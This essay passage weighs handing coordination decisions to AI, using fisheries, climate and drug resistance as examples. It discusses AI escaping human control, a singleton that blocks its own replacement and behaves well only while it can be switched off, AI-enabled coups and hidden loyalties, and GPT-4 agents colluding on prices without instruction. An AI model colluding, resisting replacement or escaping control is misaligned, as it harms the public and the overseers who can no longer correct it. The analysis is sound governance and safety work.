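Giving a system the power to decide can remove the yearly opportunity to postpone action. The governments that fish for southern bluefin tuna have done something like this without AI. By 2011, decades of overfishing had reduced the spawning stock to about 5 per cent of its original size. That year the governments adopted a formula that sets quotas from catch rates and survey results, usually for three years at a time. Scientists had first tested it on simulated stocks, and the governments agreed to follow it unless circumstances were exceptional. By 2020 the stock had recovered to about 20 per cent of its original size.

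The governments had already cut quotas in the years before they adopted the formula, so it does not deserve all the credit. But by adopting it, they settled in advance an argument they would otherwise have had every few years, with short-term profits at stake. They are accountable for its results because they chose it, and anyone with the data can recalculate the quota.

Responsibility is much less clear when people cannot easily check a decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple software, not AI, spread people's yearly earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment from those whose benefit claims did not match. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and lawfully claimed benefits for the other half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Recipients had to prove these demands wrong. By the time the government abandoned the method in 2019,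 it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission did not report on who was responsible until 2023.

A law that lets an AI system decide should therefore name the official who answers for it and the body that can overrule it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not mean a permanent loss of control, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. These conditions offer a useful test of whether people could still take the authority back. The tuna formula passes easily, but a system that also controlled the payments and records its replacement would need might fail.

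### One authority for the whole world

The tuna formula needed the consent of only a few governments, all of which want tuna to last. No authority can make nearly 200 countries obey a formula for carbon dioxide. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls the kind of world order that could do so a "singleton".

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a moral code that spreads because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Any of these could solve global coordination problems. In the ten-country game, a singleton would tax each country 1 unit and spend the money on prevention.

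In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom explains why milder measures might fail. He imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it a fixed share of their income, but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that tempting half of them took a saving of 2 per cent, this would prevent disaster only where the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. Appeals to conscience would therefore rarely be enough, even if an AI adviser worded them well.

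Slow threats do not require the surveillance that the same paper is known for imagining, in which everybody wears cameras and microphones around the neck. Emissions take time to reach dangerous levels, so the authorities can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The missing power is the ability to compel states that would rather leave the cost to others. Bostrom also warns against waiting for an emergency before creating that power. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear weapons might destroy them, and scrapping most of the weapons could have saved over ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

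New technologies are giving small groups the means to attack whole societies. Some scholars want states to respond with mass surveillance, but Torres (2019) argues in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that the spread of these technologies also weakens states' ability to enforce the law. Torres concludes that the only plausible escape is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence, a benevolent machine far more capable than people, under a new social contract. According to Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres later became a prominent critic of longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future.

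### Can institutions adapt, and could anyone trust the replacement?

Governments phased out CFCs and rebuilt the tuna stock, so the case for such an authority is wrong to assume that existing institutions cannot adapt. The weaker claim that they adapt too slowly fits the climate talks well. But the temptation to do the damage can also shrink, as it has with cheaper solar power. To make warming a threat to civilisation, Bostrom had to imagine a world with more fossil fuel, more expensive clean energy and no way to cool the planet artificially. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in the way Bostrom suggests, and warns against relying too much on governance.

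Torres's argument in particular applies poorly to slow threats, because it depends on hidden attackers whom states can no longer control. The owner of a coal power station is easy to find and pays taxes. Governments that fail to restrain that owner usually fail because they are unwilling to act or afraid of losing an election, not because they have lost power to private armies.

The case also assumes that people could make the new authority trustworthy, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. O'Neill and colleagues say that there is currently no solution to the alignment problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. Torres accepts that the problem is difficult and concludes that researchers should prioritize it.

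Even much better techniques would leave a testing problem. People can try out an ordinary system and replace it if it misbehaves. A singleton can by definition prevent threats to its own supremacy, including attempts to replace it, and nobody could observe how a machine behaves in that position without first putting it there. Good behaviour during a trial would be weaker evidence than usual, because people could still switch the machine off.

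Governments would also have to agree to create the authority. If they could agree on that, they could probably agree on a carbon tax, which would require them to give up much less. A defender could reply that governments would need to agree only once, perhaps before they knew which future problems would hurt them most. The alternative is to impose the authority by force. Bostrom notes that, in theory, a single dominant superpower could satisfy the argument from vulnerability by imposing a remedy on everyone else. Most people outside that country would regard such an authority as illegitimate, and rivals might go to war to prevent it.

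Bostrom does not say whether the benefits of strong global governance outweigh its dangers, but he does describe the dangers. When one state adopts a ruinous policy, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and its neighbours show the rest that there is a better way. A bad singleton (a single authority over the whole world) would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

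### Governments that no longer need their people

Authority could also pass to AI one office at a time, without anyone proposing a world government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could permanently deprive humanity of influence, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, but also because governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the offices, serve in the army and obey most laws without force. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order. A state that needs its people less tends to listen to them less. A government that lives on oil revenue, for example, can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and has less reason to consult anyone else. If AI did most of the work, governments could live on taxes from AI profits in much the same way.

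The same applies to slow threats such as overfishing. A ministry that relies on fishers to report their catches and watch one another has to offer them rules they will accept. If drones count every fish, and an AI system sets every quota and blocks payments to anyone who exceeds it, the ministry can enforce a rule that everyone on the coast hates. Compliance improves, but the fishers lose the leverage that made the ministry listen to them. Better compliance was one of the main reasons for wanting the system, so this loss is hard to separate from the benefit.

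No single step has to look alarming. AI administration is cheaper and faster, software doesn't take bribes, and a country that refuses it may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Losses in one area would make the others harder to defend. For instance, companies that no longer needed workers could spend some of their profits persuading voters and politicians to remove the remaining limits.

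In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. Davidson argues that people would still own the companies and the AI systems, and that governments could tax any income the systems earned for themselves. The heads of leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to prevent it. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require AI with the wrong goals or end with a small group of people holding most of the power.

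That is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it should not reassure the fishers, who gain little from the minister and the software's owners still being in charge. Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence this way and considers the risk real.

Davidson also argues that people can respond to such problems as they emerge, since gradual change leaves time to study the problems and use AI against them. The climate talks, which have had decades of good measurements, give little support to this argument. Davidson's best reason for expecting a better response to AI is that only a few countries and companies lead in it, so fewer parties would have to agree, as with the makers of CFCs.

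The two sides disagree most about whether handing over decisions is bad in itself. Davidson thinks people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Much depends on whose wishes the AI follows, since a system can faithfully serve the ministry without serving the fishers. Davidson suggests giving everybody an AI that represents their political interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply from the other side, argues that such representatives would be welcome but not enough, and that institutions should also be designed to protect individual agency. The agents on HABERMOLT tended to have similar opinions, which is a reason to agree that representatives are not enough.

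### Shared errors, lost skills and lock-in

A single system that decides for everyone is especially ill-suited to slow threats, because its mistakes take so long to show. Suppose a fish stock of 100 tonnes grows by 10 per cent a year before fishing, so fishers can safely catch 10 tonnes a year. An AI system estimates the growth at 12 per cent and sets a fixed quota of 12 tonnes a year. After five years the stock has fallen to about 88 tonnes, which officials could easily blame on bad weather or a poor survey. After ten years it has fallen to 68 tonnes, and in the nineteenth year it runs out.

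If ten agencies each made their own estimate, some would set the quota too high and others too low. Fish stocks under the lower quotas would hold steady or grow, and the other agencies could learn from the comparison that their own quotas were too high. If a single system set every quota too high, all the stocks would decline together, and there would be no healthier stock to compare them with.

Somebody also has to be competent enough to notice when the system is wrong. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, in examinations done without it, the figure fell to 22.4 per cent. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the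 fall, but the result is worrying because the doctors had practised this skill for years.

Whole offices can lose skills too. If a ministry has 40 fisheries scientists and a tenth of those remaining leave each year without being replaced, about 14 are left after ten years. The minister can still legally overrule the AI, but few people remain who could say when to do so. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they use it less. It then gets worse, which makes bypassing it look even more sensible, until nobody can effectively challenge the system. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it presents each step as more certain than it is. A ministry can break the cycle by having its scientists set some quotas without the AI every year and paying for the time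 this takes.

Lock-in occurs when a situation, good or bad, becomes very hard to reverse. A deciding system could become locked in by working well. After twenty good years, governments would have written other laws around its quotas, closed the offices that used to do the work and forgotten why anyone wanted an alternative. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, so that anyone who wants to keep one has to win the argument for it again.

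Expiry dates are a problem for slow threats because each one gives governments another chance to abandon the effort. A climate treaty, for example, could avoid this by permanently obliging countries to keep emissions under a limit, while the AI's authority to divide up that limit lapsed every five years unless renewed. If governments neither renewed it nor agreed on a replacement, the last division would stand, so they could remove the AI without escaping their commitment to limit emissions.

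### Coordination against everybody else

Tools that help people cooperate will also help them cooperate against others, and price-fixing is the best-tested example. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market over 300 rounds. The copies could see past prices but could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Each product cost 1 to make. Firms that competed normally would have charged about 1.47, while a cartel would have charged about 1.92 and made about 50% more profit.

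The models settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected those prices. Prices were higher when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability than when they included a note that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The models also wrote about avoiding price wars in their plans. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models are probably better at keeping prices high.

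Such behaviour is hard to punish because competition law usually requires an agreement, and there was none between these models. It may also happen outside the laboratory. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in German markets with two petrol stations, profit margins rose when both stations appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Companies can also collude to avoid reducing pollution. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies' engineers made the agreement in ordinary meetings. An AI broker that kept each company's plans secret could have made such a deal easier to reach and harder to discover.

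The same secrecy could help people plan a coup. Plotters have to find allies without alerting anyone who would report them, and a confidential broker could lower their risk of being exposed. A broker could also help twenty engineers who are afraid to report a polluter unless they do it together, so a simple ban on confidential tools would be a mistake.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a larger danger. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. A leader with enough capable and personally loyal AI systems might not need them. The paper recommends building systems that refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and never giving one small group sole access to the most powerful systems. A system for managing fisheries or emissions should also have no connection to the police or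 the army, so that capturing it would not help anyone take over the state.

Forethought and 80,000 Hours both acknowledge these dangers but still expect the tools to do more good than harm. Forethought argues that the benefits are very large, including helping the rest of society resist cartels and plotters, and that somebody will build the tools anyway, perhaps with less care. It also thinks some of the tools, such as open facilitation, are hard to misuse. 80,000 Hours argues that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding, unforeseen consequences or failure to find a better deal, all of which the tools could reduce.

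The point about malice is less reassuring than it sounds, because cartels and most catastrophic self-harm require only an ordinary wish for profit. A better reason for optimism is Olson's point that small groups already organise easily. Easier coordination should therefore help large groups more, but only if they can get the tools. For this reason, 80,000 Hours stresses wide access, while Forethought considers it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the harms overall.

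### Several authorities, with people deciding

A middle course would keep many overlapping authorities, such as cities, national regulators, fisheries bodies and treaty secretariats. Each would use its own AI to advise and to broker agreements, while people made the binding decisions. O'Neill and colleagues similarly prefer AI tools that increase people's autonomy to agents that act by themselves, and they propose governing AI as a commons. If an industry captured one authority, or one authority's model estimated fish stocks wrongly, the others could still notice and act.

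Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, reports simulations that favour a moderate level of AI governance in general. With too little governance, either humans or AI came to dominate the other, and with too much, neither could develop freely. This is weak evidence because the result comes from equations Chakraborty chose, not from observations of real institutions.

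The arrangement would be slow. Suppose a limit on antibiotics in farming needs approval from some of five bodies. Each body has an independent 80 per cent chance of approving it in any year, and if too few approve, all five start again the next year.

| Approvals needed | Chance of success in a given year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 1.1 years |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 1.4 years |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 3.1 years |

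Having five bodies adds little delay, but requiring all of them to agree adds about two years. Sovereign states seldom accept a rule they voted against, so climate treaties will often need unanimous approval, as in the last row. AI brokers might raise each body's chance of approving. At 95 per cent each, all five would agree in about 77 per cent of years, and the average wait would fall to 1.3 years.

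Delaying emissions cuts by two years would add about 0.04°C of warming, which may be acceptable to keep people in charge, provided the delay is not repeated at every stage. For a fishery on the edge of collapse, two years would be far too long. Delays may also become more harmful. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up change so much that the world will have to meet large challenges faster than human institutions were designed to.

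Authorities could save time in emergencies by giving an AI system a narrow power to act before they do. It might close a fishery when the stock appeared to be crashing, and the closure would end after 90 days unless officials confirmed it. If the system was wrong, the fishers would lose a season's income, which a public fund could repay. The system should have the power only to close fisheries, because a mistaken decision to allow more fishing could destroy the stock permanently.

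## When would the benefits outweigh the added risks?

An AI system that can only close a fishery for 90 days is easy to justify. Systems with wider powers are harder to judge, because the same system might prevent one catastrophe and help cause another. A small model with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose that under unaided institutions a society runs a risk *b* of catastrophic self-harm each year, for *T* years. An AI system that works as intended removes a share *e* of that risk. There is also a chance *c* that the interests it should restrain take control of it, in which case it adds a share *h* instead. Building it may carry a one-off risk *a*, for example that a very capable AI escapes human control. As long as the risks are small, relying on the system makes the society safer if

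*T* × *b* × [(1 − *c*)*e* − *ch*] > *a*

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 50 years. The system cuts this total by 30 per cent (to 3.5 per cent) if it works and raises it by 60 per cent (to 8 per cent) if somebody captures it. With a 20 per cent chance of capture, the expected risk is 4.4 per cent. The system therefore lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points, so the society should build it only if the one-off risk is smaller than that.

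If *a* is zero, *b* and *T* no longer affect the decision, and the system is worth having whenever

*c* < *e* / (*e* + *h*)

In the example, the limit is one in three. This helps because estimates of *b* are very poor, and *a* is probably close to zero for a forecaster or mediator that runs on models companies already sell. The decision then depends on how well the system works and how likely somebody is to capture it, both of which auditors can investigate.

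### Which input matters most?

Halving or doubling one input at a time changes the gain of 0.6 points as follows.

| Input | Gain if halved | Gain if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk (*b*) or number of years (*T*) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Share removed when it works (*e*) | 0 | 1.8 |
| Share added when captured (*h*) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Chance of capture (*c*) | 1.05 | −0.3 |

Effectiveness has the largest influence, and the chance of capture is the only input in the table that turns the gain into a loss. Proponents therefore need to show more than that a catastrophe is likely, because a higher yearly risk increases both the value of a good system and the harm from a bad one.

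In practice the inputs change together. An adviser that officials can ignore might remove only 5 per cent of the risk, but it might also add only 5 per cent if captured. With the same 20 per cent chance of capture, its net benefit would be 0.15 points. Assuming the adviser has no one-off risk, the stronger system is better only if its own one-off risk is below 0.45 points.

The example also assumes that a captured system does harm for all 50 years. If people notice and switch it off within five years, the gain rises from 0.6 to 1.14 points, slightly more than it would if the chance of capture were halved. Keeping the ability to replace a system may therefore be worth as much as protecting it from capture.

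The model leaves out a lot. It treats a system as either honest or captured, although an industry might influence only one quota. It counts honest mistakes only as a lower *e*, treats every catastrophe as equally bad, and ignores other uses for the money. Existing regulators can be captured too, but *b* already includes that risk.

### Published estimates of the risk

Nobody can look up the value of *b*. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next century. Ord put the risk from AI at about 10 per cent and the risk from climate change at 0.1 per cent. Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?* reports that Ord lowered the climate figure in 2024 because new evidence suggested that the most extreme warming was unlikely. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential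 risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the estimates show only the right order of magnitude.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.29 per cent a year by the specialists' estimate and 0.12 per cent by the superforecasters'.

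After four months of discussion, with money offered for persuasive arguments, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The sample of specialists was also skewed. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

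The wording of a question can affect the answer more than who answers it. In a survey of the public, people who gave odds estimated an extinction risk about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. Experts are probably less affected by the wording, but nobody discussing the result knew how much less.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent, but it reached that level. Both groups were also too optimistic about clean technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost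 $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

These surprises slightly favour AI-assisted coordination, since the tools improved faster than expected and a cheap alternative to fossil fuels came more slowly. But accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results do not show whose estimate of *b* to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which describes a newer panel, reports that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but still disagree widely about how fast and how large those effects will be.

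In a 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, a guide to their work, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to have a role in policy. The criticism applies to *a*, and anyone who uses the model to justify a dangerous system should take it seriously. It matters less to the rule for a system with no one-off risk, because that rule needs neither *a* nor *b*.

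None of the published figures measures slow threats well. Ord's estimate covers only the loss of humanity's whole future. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, fits a nuclear war or a pandemic better than drug resistance.

For drug resistance it makes more sense to count deaths, because the harm is nearly certain and only its size is in doubt. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project, an international research group, forecast in 2024 that resistant bacteria would kill some 39 million people between 2025 and 2050. If the system reduced these deaths by 12 per cent, the average reduction in risk in the example after allowing for capture, it would prevent about 4.7 million of them. But a one-off 0.06 per cent risk of human extinction, or about one in 1,800, would cancel that benefit, because it amounts to an expected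 4.7 million deaths among people now alive.

Superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, more than six times that limit, and Ord's figure for existential catastrophe is far higher. So building a superintelligence to manage antibiotics would be a mistake. But if a model already exists, only the extra risk from using it for this purpose counts towards *a*.

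### Waiting for a safer system

A society could also wait until researchers have made AI safer. In the example, each year of waiting loses a fiftieth of the 0.6-point gain, or 0.012 points. Suppose building the system today carries a one-off risk of 1 per cent, which is too high to accept, and safety research reduces that risk by a fixed share every year.

| Yearly fall in the one-off risk | Best time to build | Net gain over the 50 years |
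|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | None |
| 10% | After about 20 years | 0.24 points |
| 50% | After 6 years | 0.51 points |

If the one-off risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the first year of waiting removes 0.1 percentage points of it, about eight times the risk that waiting adds. After 20 years the one-off risk is about 0.12 per cent. Another year would remove only about 0.012 points, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

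Waiting is often more harmful than this table suggests, because the table keeps the yearly risk the same however long people wait, while real damage often accumulates. In the earlier example, the fish stock shrinks because the yearly quota is 12 tonnes instead of 10. If the ministry stops the overfishing after five years, it can restore the stock by closing the fishery for about a year and a half. If it stops after ten years, the closure has to last about four years, and if it stops after fifteen, nearly eleven.

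Warming is also very hard to reverse, but waiting for an AI system adds only the damage that the system would have prevented. A ten-year delay in all climate action adds about 0.2°C. If the system would have cut emissions by a tenth, waiting ten years for it adds about 0.02°C. For drug resistance, a 12 per cent reduction would save nearly 200,000 lives in an average year between now and 2050, so those who ask for a delay should be able to explain what it would make safer.

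*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks the same question about a much more powerful technology. It considers only people already alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence might cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. On those assumptions, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97 per cent.

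Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years when the model accounts for safety progress. The longest waits are best when progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn fastest once they have the system itself to study.

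The 97 per cent figure depends on the cure for ageing, so it does not support taking such risks for the sake of coordination. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points would add at most about three months to a life expectancy of 40 years, even if the catastrophe would have killed everyone at once. For a gain that small, Bostrom's rule allows a risk of only about 0.6 per cent.

Leaving out future people also matters, because they bear much of the harm from slow threats and would lose everything if humanity died out. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the plan was to analyse their perspective too, and that any judgement about the best timing overall would have to consider it. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in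 present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of the same trade-off, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. The people who decide when to launch may therefore be the wrong people to trust with that decision.

One of Bostrom's results does apply to more limited systems. When tests can reveal how safe a system is, it is better to set a rule for responding to the test results than to fix a launch date. For example, a fisheries authority could let an AI advise on one bay for three seasons, compare its forecasts with the catch, and extend the trial only if the AI did well. The authority would have to be willing to stop the trial if the AI did badly.

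### Should the protective tools come first?

Societies can wait for safer AI without delaying every tool. Forethought argues that people can choose which uses of AI to speed up, for example by collecting training data for negotiation systems or preparing institutions to adopt them. Speeding up a protective tool by a few months might be enough for it to arrive before the danger it guards against. Forethought thinks that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on this now.

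In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) respond to the worry that any such work would also hasten dangerous AI by arguing that it depends on the tool. A negotiation system does little to advance AI in general. It might attract investment to the field, but it would also draw talented people away from more dangerous projects, so the net effect is probably tiny. They concede that tools that automate research could have larger side effects, and would count these against building them. They also prefer speeding up good tools to slowing down bad ones, because anyone can start building a negotiation system, whereas slowing a technology down requires many competitors to agree.

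Their reply is convincing for a treaty auditor but less so for a forecaster that does its own research, because such a forecaster needs many of the same skills as an AI researcher. Having the system a few months earlier also helps much less against slow threats than against the AI dangers Forethought has in mind. In the example, having it six months earlier gains 0.006 percentage points. The order of arrival could still matter in some contests, such as the search for loopholes in a new law.

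Aguirre suggests that people build powerful tools now but hold back from systems that combine high autonomy, broad abilities and superhuman intelligence. More independent systems could follow once scientists understand how to control them and humanity as a whole has decided to build them. In the model, this means taking the smaller gain from advisers while *a* is close to zero, and postponing the large one-off risk until it has fallen.

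### AI's own electricity use

An AI system meant to limit warming can also add to it through the electricity it uses. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected this to more than double by 2030. It put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is around 0.3 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions, and AI accounts for only part of the data centres' share.

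A coordination system would need a tiny fraction of this electricity. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. Suppose a climate system carries out a million long tasks a day, each using 1 kilowatt-hour, or as much as about 4,000 such questions. Using electricity of average carbon intensity, it would emit about 164,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The Mexican offshore leak, at 37 tonnes of methane an hour, took about 55 hours to release enough methane to cause the same warming over 20 years. If the system got one such leak repaired three days sooner, it would offset its emissions for that year.

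The growth of the whole industry is a more serious concern, but using AI for treaties will hardly affect it. The agency also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by around 5 per cent in 2035, but warned that nothing currently ensures they will spread that far. Most of those savings would come from running factories, buildings and power grids more efficiently, and rebound could cancel some of them. They are not evidence that AI helps countries agree. Climate negotiations would also account for very little of what a new gas-powered data centre does, so they are a weak defence for a company building one.

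### Investing in institutions first

The money and effort could also go directly to reforming institutions. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani argue for this in AI as Normal Technology's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to improve quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove this limit, while defenders of the status quo recognise the limit but treat existing institutions as fixed.

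Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster and more efficient. Similarly, AI already finds far more methane leaks than governments act on. The system's effectiveness, *e*, therefore depends heavily on the ministry that uses it.

Slow change in organisations would also delay the benefits. Narayanan told Persuasion in July 2026 that AI's effects will unfold over decades (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*). If ministries took 20 years to learn to use the system, and it achieved nothing until then, the gain in the example would fall from 0.6 to 0.36 points.

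Suppose the society first spends its money on inspectors, laboratories and courts, and this alone removes 10 per cent of the yearly risk. The gain is 0.5 points, almost as much as from the AI system, and there is no one-off risk. Adding the AI system afterwards raises the total gain to 1.04 points, or to about 1.4 if the reforms also create independent auditors who halve the chance of capture. Spending on institutions first can therefore make AI more useful later.

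The 10 per cent is as much a guess as the other inputs, and reform has its own obstacles. The industry that would like to capture an AI system also has reason to lobby against inspectors. Many governments have had decades to strengthen their institutions and have not done so. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not assume that strengthening institutions is easy or ask anyone to choose between institutions and AI.

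Some investments, such as laboratories that can identify resistant bacteria, are worthwhile however AI develops. These laboratories help doctors choose treatments today and supply the data that AI forecasts need. Reference laboratories are also a more specific thing to fund than "better governance".

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan emphasize resilience, which *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Both focus mainly on the dangers of AI, but resilience has an advantage against slow threats too. A country that builds a sea wall keeps most of the benefit, so it does not need other countries to pay their share. However, the wall does not stop the warming, and the countries that need one most may be unable to afford it. Vaccines do better against antibiotic resistance, because they protect the people who receive them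 and also prevent infections that doctors would otherwise treat with antibiotics.
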